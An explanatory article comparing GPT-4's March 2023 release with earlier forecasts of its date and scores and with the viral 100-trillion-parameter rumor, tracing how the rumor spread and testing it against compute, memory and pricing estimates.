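# GPT-4's 2023 release compared with forecasts and popular rumors

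## What GPT-4 was and how a release is compared with expectations

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, after about two years of public speculation. Forecasters had predicted when it would be released and assigned probabilities to the test scores that models would reach by then. Critics had listed things it would still get wrong, and a rumor had spread online that it would have 100 trillion parameters. The usual summary since then is that GPT-4 beat the careful forecasts but fell short of the hype. Testing that summary requires the facts of the release and a fixed method for comparing outcomes with expectations.

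### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier language model that used its whole network on every word. The paper's main finding was that a model this large could pick up a task from worked examples in its prompt, typically 10 to 100, with no further training. Researchers call this few-shot use, and most of the scores below come from it. The model's context, the text it could read at once, was limited to 2,048 tokens, each a word or part of a word.

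GPT-3.5 arrived much more quietly. It was a series of models that OpenAI trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. AIwire (2022) reported that the company had not announced it before ChatGPT appeared, though the model behind ChatGPT had finished training in early 2022, according to OpenAI (2022). So for most of that year, OpenAI had a successor to GPT-3 that most outsiders didn't know by name.

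ChatGPT was a GPT-3.5 model adapted for conversation. Human trainers wrote sample dialogues and ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI trained the model towards the kind of reply that people ranked highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI opened it to the public as a free preview on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). When GPT-4 came out, a person's point of comparison was three and a half months old if they had first met these systems through ChatGPT, and nearly three years old if they had last looked closely at GPT-3.

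### The release of 14 March 2023

OpenAI's announcement, which Willison (2023) quoted on his blog the same day, described a model that takes in text and images and produces text. At first the public could only give it text, because image input was still a research preview that OpenAI was preparing with a single partner company. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, could use GPT-4 up to a cap, and developers who wanted to build on it joined a waitlist. The standard version had a context of 8,192 tokens. A second version, open to fewer people, had a context of 32,768 tokens, or about 50 pages of text, sixteen times the length of GPT-3's context.

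OpenAI spent six months adjusting GPT-4's behavior before releasing it, and one of the exam results it published came from a copy dated 16 December 2022. Most of the model's training data ended in September 2021.

The headline result in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) was a score of 86.4% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. Other scores from the report appear below, beside the best result from any other system, including systems tuned for that specific test.

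| Test | Subject | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects | 70.0 | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag | everyday common sense | 85.5 | 95.3 | 85.6 |
| HumanEval | short Python programs | 48.1 | 67.0 | 65.8 |
| GSM-8K | grade-school mathematics | 57.1 | 92.0 | 87.3 |
| DROP | reading and arithmetic | 64.1 | 80.9 | 88.4 |

Some of these scores are more reliable than others. OpenAI searched the training data for test questions and found about 0.6% of MMLU, too little to matter. It also found 25% of HumanEval, but GPT-4's score fell only to about 65.6% when those problems were excluded. The GSM-8K score overstates GPT-4's ability more, because OpenAI had included part of that test's practice set in the training data and let GPT-4 reason step by step before answering.

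GPT-4's results on tests written for people were also uneven. It scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, but its rating in Codeforces programming contests was below the 5th percentile. On the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, it got 2 out of 5, the same as GPT-3.5. OpenAI wrote that in casual conversation the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "can be subtle".

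OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, training compute and the make-up of its data out of the report, citing competition and safety. As a result, people could check predictions of test scores on release day but not predictions of the parameter count.

None of these scores describes current AI. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that one site could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, described OpenAI data in which its models' error in predicting code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

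### Parameters, compute, MMLU and MATH

Parameters are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. People often use the parameter count as a rough measure of a model's size. This works well enough for GPT-3, which uses all 175 billion of its parameters to process every token. It works less well for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Such a model has a total parameter count and a much smaller active count, and a claim about "its parameters" could refer to either.

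Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, explains the usual way to approximate it. Running a token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

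Outsiders have to estimate GPT-4's training compute from secondhand reports about the hardware and how long it ran. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 67 times the figure for GPT-3, and labels the estimate low-precision. Its guide allows estimates of this kind an error of up to about 31 times in either direction, so 67 is a best guess and the true multiple could be much higher or lower.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected its 15,908 questions, many from practice exams, for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%. Untrained people recruited online got 34.5%, the largest GPT-3 got 43.9%, and the paper estimated expert level at about 89.8%. That estimate uses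 a 95th-percentile candidate's score on each real exam where one was known, and educated guesses for the rest. The useful range of scores is therefore 25% to about 90%, and GPT-4 scored near the top of it. With about 14,000 scored questions, luck in the choice of questions moves a result by only a few tenths of a point.

MATH is a harder kind of test. It has 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The model has to produce each answer itself, and a program compares it with the correct one, so guessing rarely works. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) tested the models of the day, which scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. They also gave 20 of the problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical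 Olympiad solved 18. OpenAI's table of academic results for GPT-4 does not include MATH, though the company had mixed some of the test's practice problems into the model's training data.

### Setting an outcome against an expectation

On MMLU, GPT-4 scored 16.4 points higher than GPT-3.5, 42.5 higher than GPT-3 and 11.2 higher than the best rival system. These gains do not measure how surprising the result was, because someone who had expected a score of 86% would have learned almost nothing from it, however large the jump from the previous model. Measuring surprise requires a *baseline*, which is what a stated person or group expected at a stated date.

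A comparison should identify the quantity being forecast as carefully as the holder and the date. The best MMLU score of any model by June is not the same quantity as GPT-4's score, so a forecast of one can be right while a forecast of the other is wrong. Units can also mislead. OpenAI's announcement reported that GPT-4 scored 40% higher than GPT-3.5 on the company's internal tests of factual accuracy, while the technical report gave the difference as 19 percentage points. Both figures can be right if GPT-3.5 scored about 48%, since 40% of 48 is about 19.

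A forecast's median is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall below. The *sign of the surprise* records whether a score was above or below the median, or whether a date was before or after it.

Whether a model beats expectations depends on which forecast it is compared with. Suppose a new model scores 80 on a test, five points above Ruth's median forecast and five points below Ivan's. They can agree about everything the model can do and still disagree about whether it disappointed, and learning more about the model would not settle the disagreement.

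How much the five points matter depends on the spread of each forecast. The *percentile of the outcome* measures this as the share of the forecast's probability that lay below what happened. An outcome at the 50th percentile equals the forecast's median, and one at the 99th is far into the upper tail. If the forecast is a normal (bell) curve, the percentile depends only on the outcome minus the median, divided by the standard deviation. In the example below, Ruth and Ivan each have a wide forecast and then a narrow one.

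| Forecast | Median | Standard deviation | Gap in standard deviations | Percentile of a score of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, wide | 75 | 10 | +0.5 | 69th |
| Ruth, narrow | 75 | 2 | +2.5 | 99.4th |
| Ivan, wide | 85 | 10 | −0.5 | 31st |
| Ivan, narrow | 85 | 2 | −2.5 | 0.6th |

With the wide forecast, Ruth had given a score of 80 or more about a 31% chance, so the result needs little explanation. With the narrow one, she had given it about a 1 in 160 chance, so something in her picture of the field was probably wrong. But the wide forecast committed her to very little, since a score of 70 would have fit it just as well.

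A bell curve is only an approximation of a real forecast. Ivan's wide curve puts about 7% of its probability on scores above 100, which no model can reach, so it is better to read the percentile from the forecaster's full distribution if one was published. Often only a few points are available, such as a median and a 90th percentile. An outcome above the highest of these can be described only as "above the 90th percentile". It also takes more than one outcome to show that a forecaster's probabilities were wrong, because even someone whose probabilities are exactly right will see about one result in twenty land above the 95th percentile.

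People also revise their forecasts, so a comparison has to specify the date on which the forecast stood, called its *vintage*. Suppose Ruth raises her January median of 75 to 82 in June, after a rival model does well. The final score of 80 is then above her January forecast and below her June one, so whether she expected less depends on which vintage is used.

All this works in full only for a probability forecast, one that assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. Many recorded expectations are single numbers. In the MATH paper, Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that if accuracy kept rising with model size as it had so far, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. They took this as a sign that the field needed new algorithms. If a model reached 40% with fewer parameters, that would show that the trend had broken or the methods had changed. One could then report the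 factor by which the estimate was off, but not a percentile, because the calculation assigned no probabilities.

A rumor provides even less to compare a release with. The 100-trillion-parameter figure circulated without a probability, and most of the people who shared it were in no position to know. *Hype* here means widely shared claims about a coming product that have neither a stated probability nor an informed source. We can check whether such a claim was true, but it is much harder to tell how confidently anyone believed it, because people can share a number without believing it.

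## Forecasts of the release date, 2021 to 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-4 almost seven months later than one crowd of forecasters expected and about two months earlier than another crowd expected. Both crowds made their forecasts on the same website.

### The question from 2021

Metaculus is a website where people give probabilities for future events. For a question about a date, each forecaster spreads probability over the possible dates. Metaculus publishes a community prediction based on the median of these forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* (Barnett, 2021) opened on the site on 18 June 2021 and closed to new forecasts on 1 September. Thirty-seven people took part, and the community median for the announcement date was 21 August 2022.

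OpenAI announced GPT-4 559 days after the question closed, 205 days later than the median forecast of 354 days. Extrapolating from earlier releases would have been less accurate. OpenAI had released GPT in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, which pointed to GPT-4 in 2021, and some people expected it then. The 37 forecasters allowed for a slowdown but underestimated it.

Metaculus never scored their forecasts. It resolved the question as "ambiguous", with a date of 1 January 2023, ten weeks before the release. The label is confusing because it was clear that OpenAI had not announced GPT-4 by that date. Until April 2023, Metaculus used "ambiguous" both when nobody could establish what had happened and when the facts were clear but an assumption behind the question had failed. It then added the label "annulled" for the second case.

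The question most likely resolved as "ambiguous" because of the "if" in its title. It probably covered announcements up to the end of 2022, and when that period ended without one, there was no date to score. This is an inference from the dates and the site's rules, but another question fits the same pattern. Barnett (2022), *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used*, asked about training compute and also resolved as "ambiguous" on the first day of a year, 1 January 2025, when it was due to close. OpenAI had announced the model in time but had not disclosed the compute figure.

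The "if" probably affected the forecasters' record. Metaculus can resolve a plain "when" question as later than the last date on its scale, as it did when it resolved a question about a SpaceX rocket as "> March 29, 2022". Had it treated the GPT-4 question this way, people who had put most of their probability on 2022 would have lost points. Instead, they lost no points, and their miss does not appear among the site's scored questions.

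The "if" may also have changed what the median meant. If only an announcement before 2023 could earn points, forecasters did best by predicting the date on the assumption that it would fall before 2023. For example, someone who in September 2021 thought each of the next 24 months equally likely had a real median of the end of August 2022. But only the first 16 of those months could count, and the median of those is the end of April 2022. The 37 forecasters may therefore have expected a later date than the one on record, in which case 205 days overstates their error. Their recorded median also fell about three quarters of the way through the period from September 2021 to the end of 2022, which suggests that they thought the later months more likely and probably gave 2023 a serious chance too.

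### The last months before the release

By February 2023 the expected date had moved well past the original one. McAleese's *GPT-4 Predictions* (2023), an essay predicting GPT-4's abilities, reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance of release by May 2023 and about 93% by the end of the year. GPT-4 was released earlier than this forecast suggested, on 14 March, which was seven weeks before the start of May and eleven weeks before its end.

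GPT-4's release was earlier than the forecast's median, but not by a surprising amount. If the forecast, as it stood in mid-February, spread the first 50% of its probability evenly from then until May, the chance of a release that early was roughly one in six (13% to 18%, depending on whether "by May" means the beginning or the end of the month).

Rumors about the release date were fairly accurate. *gpt-4 prediction*, a blog post from before the release, repeated "word on the street" that OpenAI would release the model in early 2023. Some people who followed the field on Twitter expected it in February, so to them GPT-4 came out roughly on schedule.

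On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, the price of a "yes" share works as a probability, so the markets show how expectations moved from week to week. In late 2022 traders were optimistic about a quick release, but prices began to fall as 2023 started without one. They rose sharply in February, when Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine that many people suspected of running on GPT-4. Prices jumped again after Andreas Braun, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Germany, said at a company event on 9 March that the release was imminent. OpenAI announced the model five days later.

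Some of the money came from people who claimed to have inside information. One of them reportedly staked everything on a release by a certain date and lost because OpenAI launched later than planned. Knowing a company's plan is a large advantage, but the plan can change. These people traded from anonymous accounts, so it is hard to tell how much they moved the price.

### Which event was the release?

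The comparisons so far use 14 March as the outcome for every forecast, but GPT-4 could be said to have arrived on other dates too.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, the same month as the 2021 median forecast. OpenAI released the model 195 to 225 days after training ended, depending on the day in August, and the forecasters' 205-day error falls within that range. One could credit them with predicting when OpenAI would have the model but not how long it would wait to release it, though this is generous because the question was about an announcement. Someone who expected training to end in May 2022, followed by three months of testing, would have given the same median and been wrong about both parts.

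"Finished training" also has a narrow meaning here, because the model that the public received did not yet exist in August. That month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for dangerous behavior in early versions. It used data from ChatGPT, which opened to the public only at the end of November, to train GPT-4 to invent fewer facts. It tested the launch version internally on 10 March, four days before the release. Observers later disagreed about whether OpenAI had deliberately slowed down, and the dates don't settle the question. Some thought it had held back a working model for safety, and others replied that fine-tuning a model for use takes months anyway.

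The next candidate is the new Bing preview, through which outside users had access to an early version of GPT-4 from about 7 February. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, confirmed on the afternoon of 14 March that anyone who had used the preview in the previous five weeks had used the model. GeekWire described the connection as "largely assumed but never confirmed", although traders on Manifold had been less sure, and a market on the question hovered between 50% and 60%. Bing was one of many consumers' first encounters with generative AI, according to Fortune (2023), and some of them had used GPT-4 for weeks without knowing it.

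Whether the Bing preview was a public release depends on the definition, since people had to join a waitlist. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will Microsoft's AI-powered “new Bing” be available to the public* stayed open while the waitlist still functioned. The initiative's staff judged that the waitlist had effectively ended on 19 March, when Microsoft changed the main button on its sign-up page from "Join the Waitlist" to "Sign in to chat". By that standard, Bing became public five days after GPT-4 did.

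A market on Polymarket, a real-money betting site, had rules that left less to judgment. Struct, which records trades there, lists a market on whether OpenAI would release GPT-4 by 31 May 2023, with 56 traders and a volume of about $118,000. The rules counted a public beta but not a closed one. They also required the model to be named GPT-4 or to succeed GPT-3 in the same way that GPT-3 had succeeded GPT-2. The Bing chatbot, which had a waitlist, did not qualify. OpenAI launched GPT-4 for paying subscribers, with a waitlist for developers. The last recorded trades put "yes" at 99 cents on the dollar, so traders had little doubt that the launch met the rules. Question writers have since become more explicit. For example, Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model*, a market on GPT-5, excluded previews like the one GPT-4 had through Microsoft.

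| Event | Date | Against the 2021 median (21 August 2022) | Against the February 2023 median (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finishes training | August 2022 | between 20 days early and 10 days late | already past |
| Bing preview opens | about 7 February 2023 | 170 days late | 12 to 16 weeks early |
| OpenAI announces and releases GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 205 days late | 7 to 11 weeks early |
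| Bing's waitlist effectively ends | 19 March 2023 | 210 days late | 6 to 10 weeks early |

Measured by any event the public could see, GPT-4 came later than the 2021 forecast and earlier than the 2023 one. The choice of event considerably changes the size of the gap, but it changes the direction only if the end of training is used, which outsiders could not observe at the time.

### What silence does to a forecast

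The two medians are about nine months apart. Much of that difference can be explained by the passage of time alone, because each day without a release ruled out that day as the release date. News also moved the medians, including ChatGPT's success and an interview that OpenAI's chief executive gave in January 2023.

A forecaster who is sure that a model will come out within ten months, and thinks every month equally likely, gives each month a 10% chance. The median is the end of month five. If four months pass without a release, the forecaster has no reason to favor any of the remaining six, and so spreads the 40% that was on the first four equally among them. Each rises from 10% to about 17%. Half of the probability is now on months five, six and seven, so the median moves to the end of month seven.

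| Months without a release | Chance of release in the next month | Median date | Wait until the median | Chance of release by the end of month five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | end of month 5 | 5 months | 50% |
| 2 | 12.5% | end of month 6 | 4 months | 37.5% |
| 4 | 16.7% | end of month 7 | 3 months | 16.7% |

Each month without a release makes the median release date half a month later, but the remaining wait still shortens, from five months to three. In the last column, the price of a market with a fixed deadline falls from 50% to about 17%, even though a release in the coming month has become more likely. Manifold's markets fell in much this way in early 2023. A falling price on "released by this date" is easily mistaken for growing doubt about the product, when it may only mean that the deadline is closer.

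If the model then comes out at the end of month six, it is a month late by the original forecast and a month early by the revised one. In between, the forecaster made no mistake and learned only that the model was not out yet. Forecasts for GPT-4 followed the same pattern over a longer period. By February 2023, the median date forecast in 2021 was more than five months past, so any new forecast had to have a later median.

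The slip in the median does not show that the first forecast was too optimistic, either. That forecast gave a 40% chance of a release in the first four months, at month two on average, and a 60% chance of no release by then, in which case the expected date would be month seven. The weighted average is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 5, which was the original expected date. The first forecast had therefore already accounted for both an early release and a later expected date if none came.

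How much a month without a release changes a forecast depends on how the forecast spreads its probability over time. If someone puts the chance of release at 10% every month, however long they have already waited, their median date is always about six and a half months away, so each month without a release moves it back by a month. Waiting can also lower the chance that the model will come out at all. Suppose a person gives even odds that the company has shelved the model, and otherwise spreads the probability evenly over the next ten months. After four months without a release, the chance that the model will still come out within the ten has dropped from 50% to 37.5%. By February 2023 hardly anyone on Metaculus held a view like that about GPT-4, since forecasters there gave about a 93% chance of a release within the year.

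The actual 2021 and 2023 figures came from different questions and probably from different people, so the change between them is not one group revising its own belief. Silence accounts for the direction of the change and could account for much of its size. It is unknown how much of the rest came from news and how much from a different set of forecasters.

### Is the last forecast the only fair baseline?

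One could object that it seems unfair to count the 2021 forecast, which forecasters dropped long ago. They are supposed to change their minds as they learn more, and Metaculus encourages them to do so while a question is open. On this view, GPT-4 was early, because it should be compared with the latest forecast, which was based on the most information.

Someone deciding in early March 2023 whether to build a product on GPT-3.5 or wait should have used the latest forecast and ignored the one from 2021, so the objection is right about that use. But the last forecast is a poor measure of how surprising the release was, because it may already reflect news of the outcome. Metaculus' question *In 2023 will OpenAI release GPT-4?* drew 151 forecasters and resolved as yes, with a final community prediction of 99.9%. That figure makes the release look like no surprise to anyone, but it shows very little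 about how well people had foreseen it, since forecasters can get that close to certainty by reading the news. Similarly, a Manifold price from 10 March reflects what Braun had said the day before.

A forecast made before an event puts all its probability on future dates, so its median is also in the future. If the event happens soon after the forecast, it comes before the median and counts as early. This would have been true of GPT-4 whether OpenAI had released it in 2021 or 2025, and only a forecaster who knew the exact day could have avoided it. Because an event will almost always be early by the latest forecast, being early in this sense is weak evidence that AI was moving faster than people thought.

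Metaculus scores forecasters for every day their forecast stands, so someone who was confident early does better than someone who became confident the day before the question was settled. The community scored 17.0 on the 2023 question, even though its final forecast was 99.9%. In Metaculus's example, a steady 80% on an event that happens earns 70. The low score doesn't necessarily mean the crowd had doubts, because when an event settles a question early, forecasters keep only the points they have gathered so far, and GPT-4 came out with more than nine months of 2023 left.

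A fairer method is to choose forecasts by how long before the release they were made. About eighteen months before, forecasters expected GPT-4 too soon, while about a month before, they expected it slightly too late. The first result is more informative because the release could have come well before or well after the median forecast. But it is a single outcome, forecast by 37 people, and the question's wording may have made their median earlier.

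Choosing a short-range baseline takes more care because the news leaked in stages. Forecasts made after 9 March reflect Braun's statement. Those made after 7 February may reflect the suspicion that Bing was already running on GPT-4, which could also have affected the February figures that McAleese reported. A baseline for what people expected before GPT-4 was in use has to come from January 2023 or earlier. In January, Manifold's traders were losing confidence in a quick release, and the first outside users of Bing were weeks away from trying the model.

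## The rumor of 100 trillion parameters

The most widely shared prediction about GPT-4 was that it would have 100 trillion parameters, 571 times as many as GPT-3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied this twice before the release, to a small audience in 2021 and in a public interview in January 2023. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published GPT-4's size, but the most detailed leak put it at about 1.8 trillion parameters. If that is right, GPT-4 had about ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, and the rumored figure was about 56 times the actual number.

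### Where the number came from

A common estimate is that the human brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In a short video from August 2020, *GPT-3 vs Human Brain*, the podcaster Lex Fridman estimated that training a language model with one parameter per synapse would cost $2.6 billion at that year's prices. He called this hypothetical model "GPT-4HB" but did not claim that OpenAI planned to build it. He also warned that the brain might have ten times as many synapses, and that approximating it might take a much larger network.

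A year later the number appeared again, this time with OpenAI as its supposed source. *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* (Knight, 2021), a *Wired* article, quoted Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip maker Cerebras. Cerebras had just announced hardware that it said could run a network with 120 trillion parameters, when the largest existing models had about one trillion. "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," Feldman said. He added that it would not be ready for "several years".

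Feldman was better placed than most people to know, because Cerebras had talked to OpenAI's engineers and Altman was one of its investors. But Feldman was also selling hardware for models of almost exactly this size, which nobody had yet built. Cerebras had tested its cluster with made-up parameters. In the same article, Altman considered a GPT 100 times larger than GPT-3, or about 17.5 trillion parameters. He was "optimistic" that it would be smarter but said it was hard to be sure.

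It is unknown what OpenAI told Feldman, but he may have heard a multiple and taken it for a parameter count. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a report for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, wrote that OpenAI had wanted to scale up 100 times from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The estimated increase in training compute was not far from that, at about 67 times. An anonymous Reddit user, jadecitrusmint, claimed that acquaintances at OpenAI expected the next model to be "around 100-1000x", without saying which quantity would increase. The comment is weak evidence about OpenAI's plans, but it shows how easily a multiple could spread without the quantity it referred to.

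Feldman had some access to OpenAI, so his statement became hype, in the sense used here, only as other people repeated it.

### How the caveats fell away

In September 2021 the AI writer Alberto Romero published an article headlined "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters—500x the Size of GPT-3". It drew about 100,000 views, mostly from Google searches, and for a while it and *Wired* were the only sources for the claim. Romero later apologized in *GPT-4: A Viral Case of AI Misinformation*, where he described dropping Feldman's "about" and writing that GPT-4 would come out in "a few years" after quoting "several years" in full.

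Feldman had described a model that was both enormous and years away, so anyone who came to believe that GPT-4 was close had a reason to doubt that it was the model he meant. Romero made this point himself. A release in early 2023 would come only about a year and a half after the interview, so Feldman may have had a later model in mind even though he called it GPT-4.

Altman contradicted the number soon after Romero's article appeared. In September 2021 he took questions at an online meetup of about 250 people, mostly from LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss AI and its risks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI: First insights into GPT-4 and the possible AI future*, he said a model with 100 trillion parameters was a long way off and OpenAI was not aiming for that size with GPT-4. He expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than GPT-3 but to need far more compute. Most of the improvement, he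 expected, would come from better data and algorithms and more precise fine-tuning.

Few people could have learned of this denial. Nobody recorded the meetup, Altman had asked the audience not to publish what he said, and a summary that one attendee posted was taken down at his request. Another attendee complained that the summary left out Altman's hedges and got some things wrong, and its author replied that the notes were not verbatim. According to the notes, GPT-4 would handle only text, but the finished model also accepted images.

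So people who followed OpenAI closely had good reason to drop the figure of 100 trillion, but weaker reason to replace it with any particular number, as some did. In an online discussion, *GPT-3 not being trained on even one pass of its training dataset*, one commenter wrote that "we know it's about the same size, from the Q&A". This prediction was more careful than the rumor, but it came from a loose summary of an informal talk.

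Romero waited until April 2022 to report the denial. His new article drew about 200,000 views, twice as many as the one it corrected, and he later added a notice to the original saying it was out of date. By then people had begun to share the number as a picture, so it spread without his article.

### The circles and the denial of January 2023

The picture showed a small circle for GPT-3 beside an enormous one for GPT-4. Romero had seen versions of it well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but they spread much further afterwards. Two versions together had 5 million views on Twitter, fifty times as many as his 2021 article. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* reproduced a typical post by Simon Høiberg from 11 January 2023. Høiberg gave the two parameter counts without a source and wrote that GPT-4 would launch soon and make ChatGPT "look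 like a toy". He was right about the timing, but his post left out Feldman's estimate of "several years".

About a week after GPT-4's release, Fridman told Altman that he thought the image came from a presentation he had given when GPT-3 was new, in which he compared neural networks with the brain. He said he had used the name GPT-4 when he should have said "GPT-N", and a journalist had taken a snapshot. Romero blamed his own article. Both may be right, if the image came from Fridman and the claim that OpenAI was building such a model came from Feldman through Romero.

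Altman publicly denied the rumor in January 2023, in an interview with StrictlyVC, a venture-capital newsletter. The interviewer described a graphic comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 and asked whether it was accurate. Altman, who had seen it on Twitter, called it "complete bullshit". In clips from the interview in the video *GPT 4 - hype vs reality*, he also called the rumor mill ridiculous and said people were "begging to be disappointed, and they will be". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody of the graphic on 20 January.

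Altman's remark about disappointment concerned what GPT-4 could do; he explained that people expected artificial general intelligence, an AI about as capable as a person, and that OpenAI didn't have one. On size, he rejected the graphic without giving a number. Futurism wondered whether he was shrewdly playing down expectations, a reasonable suspicion about an executive with a product to launch. However, the rumor can be checked without relying on his word.

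### Could OpenAI have trained such a model?

Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, so the compute needed for a 100-trillion-parameter model depends on how much text it is trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that a fixed amount of compute produces the best model with about 20 training tokens per parameter. This is known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained to test it. The table applies the formula to 100 trillion parameters with three amounts of text and compares the results with the estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.

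| Amount of text | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4's estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per parameter | 2,000 trillion | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | about 57,000 |
| The same amount as GPT-3 | 300 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | about 9 |
| As much as GPT-4's compute allows | 35 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |

The calculation in the first row was far from feasible. According to the SemiAnalysis leak, discussed below, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at a cost of about $63 million. The same chips would need roughly 15,000 years to do the first-row calculation, at a cost of about $3.5 trillion.

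OpenAI might have been able to train the model in the second row, with about two years on those chips and about $530 million. But that model would have had only one token of training text for every 333 parameters, compared with almost two tokens per parameter for GPT-3. With so little text, most of the extra parameters would have been wasted. In the third row, which assumes the compute OpenAI probably used, the model would have been trained on about a ninth as much text as GPT-3.

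Fridman's estimate of $2.6 billion belongs to the second row. He multiplied GPT-3's training cost of $4.6 million by 571, the ratio of the two parameter counts. This assumes the same amount of training text as GPT-3. Training on 20 tokens per parameter at the same price per operation would cost about $18 trillion.

Holding Feldman or his readers to the first row would be unfair, because nobody had published the Chinchilla rule in August 2021. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) explains that earlier scaling laws recommended far more parameters per token. Someone checking the claim in 2021 would have got a figure between the first two rows. Nine times GPT-4's compute is still 571 times GPT-3's, a huge increase but not an absurd one for a model several years away. By January 2023, 100 trillion parameters was a much poorer guess, because the Chinchilla result was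 public and the model was supposedly about to launch.

Another weakness of the calculation is that it assumes the model uses every parameter for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the compute depends only on the active parameters. A 100-trillion-parameter model that used about 16% of its parameters for each token, the share that the leak gives for GPT-4, would need about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. That is only a third more than the estimate for GPT-4, so compute alone doesn't rule out a very large and very sparse model.

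Memory is a more serious obstacle, because a computer has to store all the parameters, active or not. A parameter typically takes two bytes, so one trillion parameters fill 2 terabytes. *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks* calculates that holding them takes 50 A100 chips with 40 gigabytes of memory each. One hundred trillion would take 5,000 such chips per copy of the model, and training would need even more memory. According to the leak, OpenAI ran each copy of GPT-4 on 128 chips. At 1.8 trillion parameters, the model would fill 90 of the 40-gigabyte chips, so the leaked figure of 128 is plausible.

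The price of GPT-4 is also strong evidence against the rumor. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of output. Erdil estimated that a version of GPT-4 scaled up 50 times, to around 100 trillion parameters, would cost about $3,000 per million tokens to use, even on the faster chips of late 2024. It is hard to believe that OpenAI opened a service to the public at a fiftieth of a reasonable price, though it could have sold some access at a loss.

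### The leaked size

On release day, OpenAI confirmed only that GPT-4 was larger than its predecessor, and only in passing. Kahn (2023) interviewed several of the researchers for *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*. One of them, Jakub Pachocki, said the model's increased size seemed to be part of the reason it was more accurate.

Ten days after the release, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) stated that GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters. The article drew on eight people familiar with the company's history but didn't attribute the number to any of them. OpenAI declined to comment. In Semafor's favor, as The Decoder pointed out, it had reported before the official announcement that GPT-4 was going into Bing.

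In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz said that GPT-4 consisted of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) quoted Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the machine-learning software PyTorch, who wrote that he "might have heard the same" and that people seemed to be passing such information around without wanting to say it aloud. Chintala's comment makes it less likely that Hotz invented the claim, but both men may have heard it from the same person.

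The SemiAnalysis report followed on 10 July. In its free part, Patel and Wong wrote that GPT-4 had more than 1 trillion parameters and did not use all of them at once. The details were for paying subscribers but soon leaked, and Thompson (2023) preserved a summary in *GPT-4*, a running collection of notes on the model. According to the summary, GPT-4 has 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, plus about 55 billion shared parameters used for every token. The model selects two of the experts for each token.

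These numbers give two sizes for the same model:

- Total parameters: 16 × 111 billion + 55 billion ≈ 1.8 trillion
- Active parameters: 2 × 111 billion + 55 billion ≈ 280 billion

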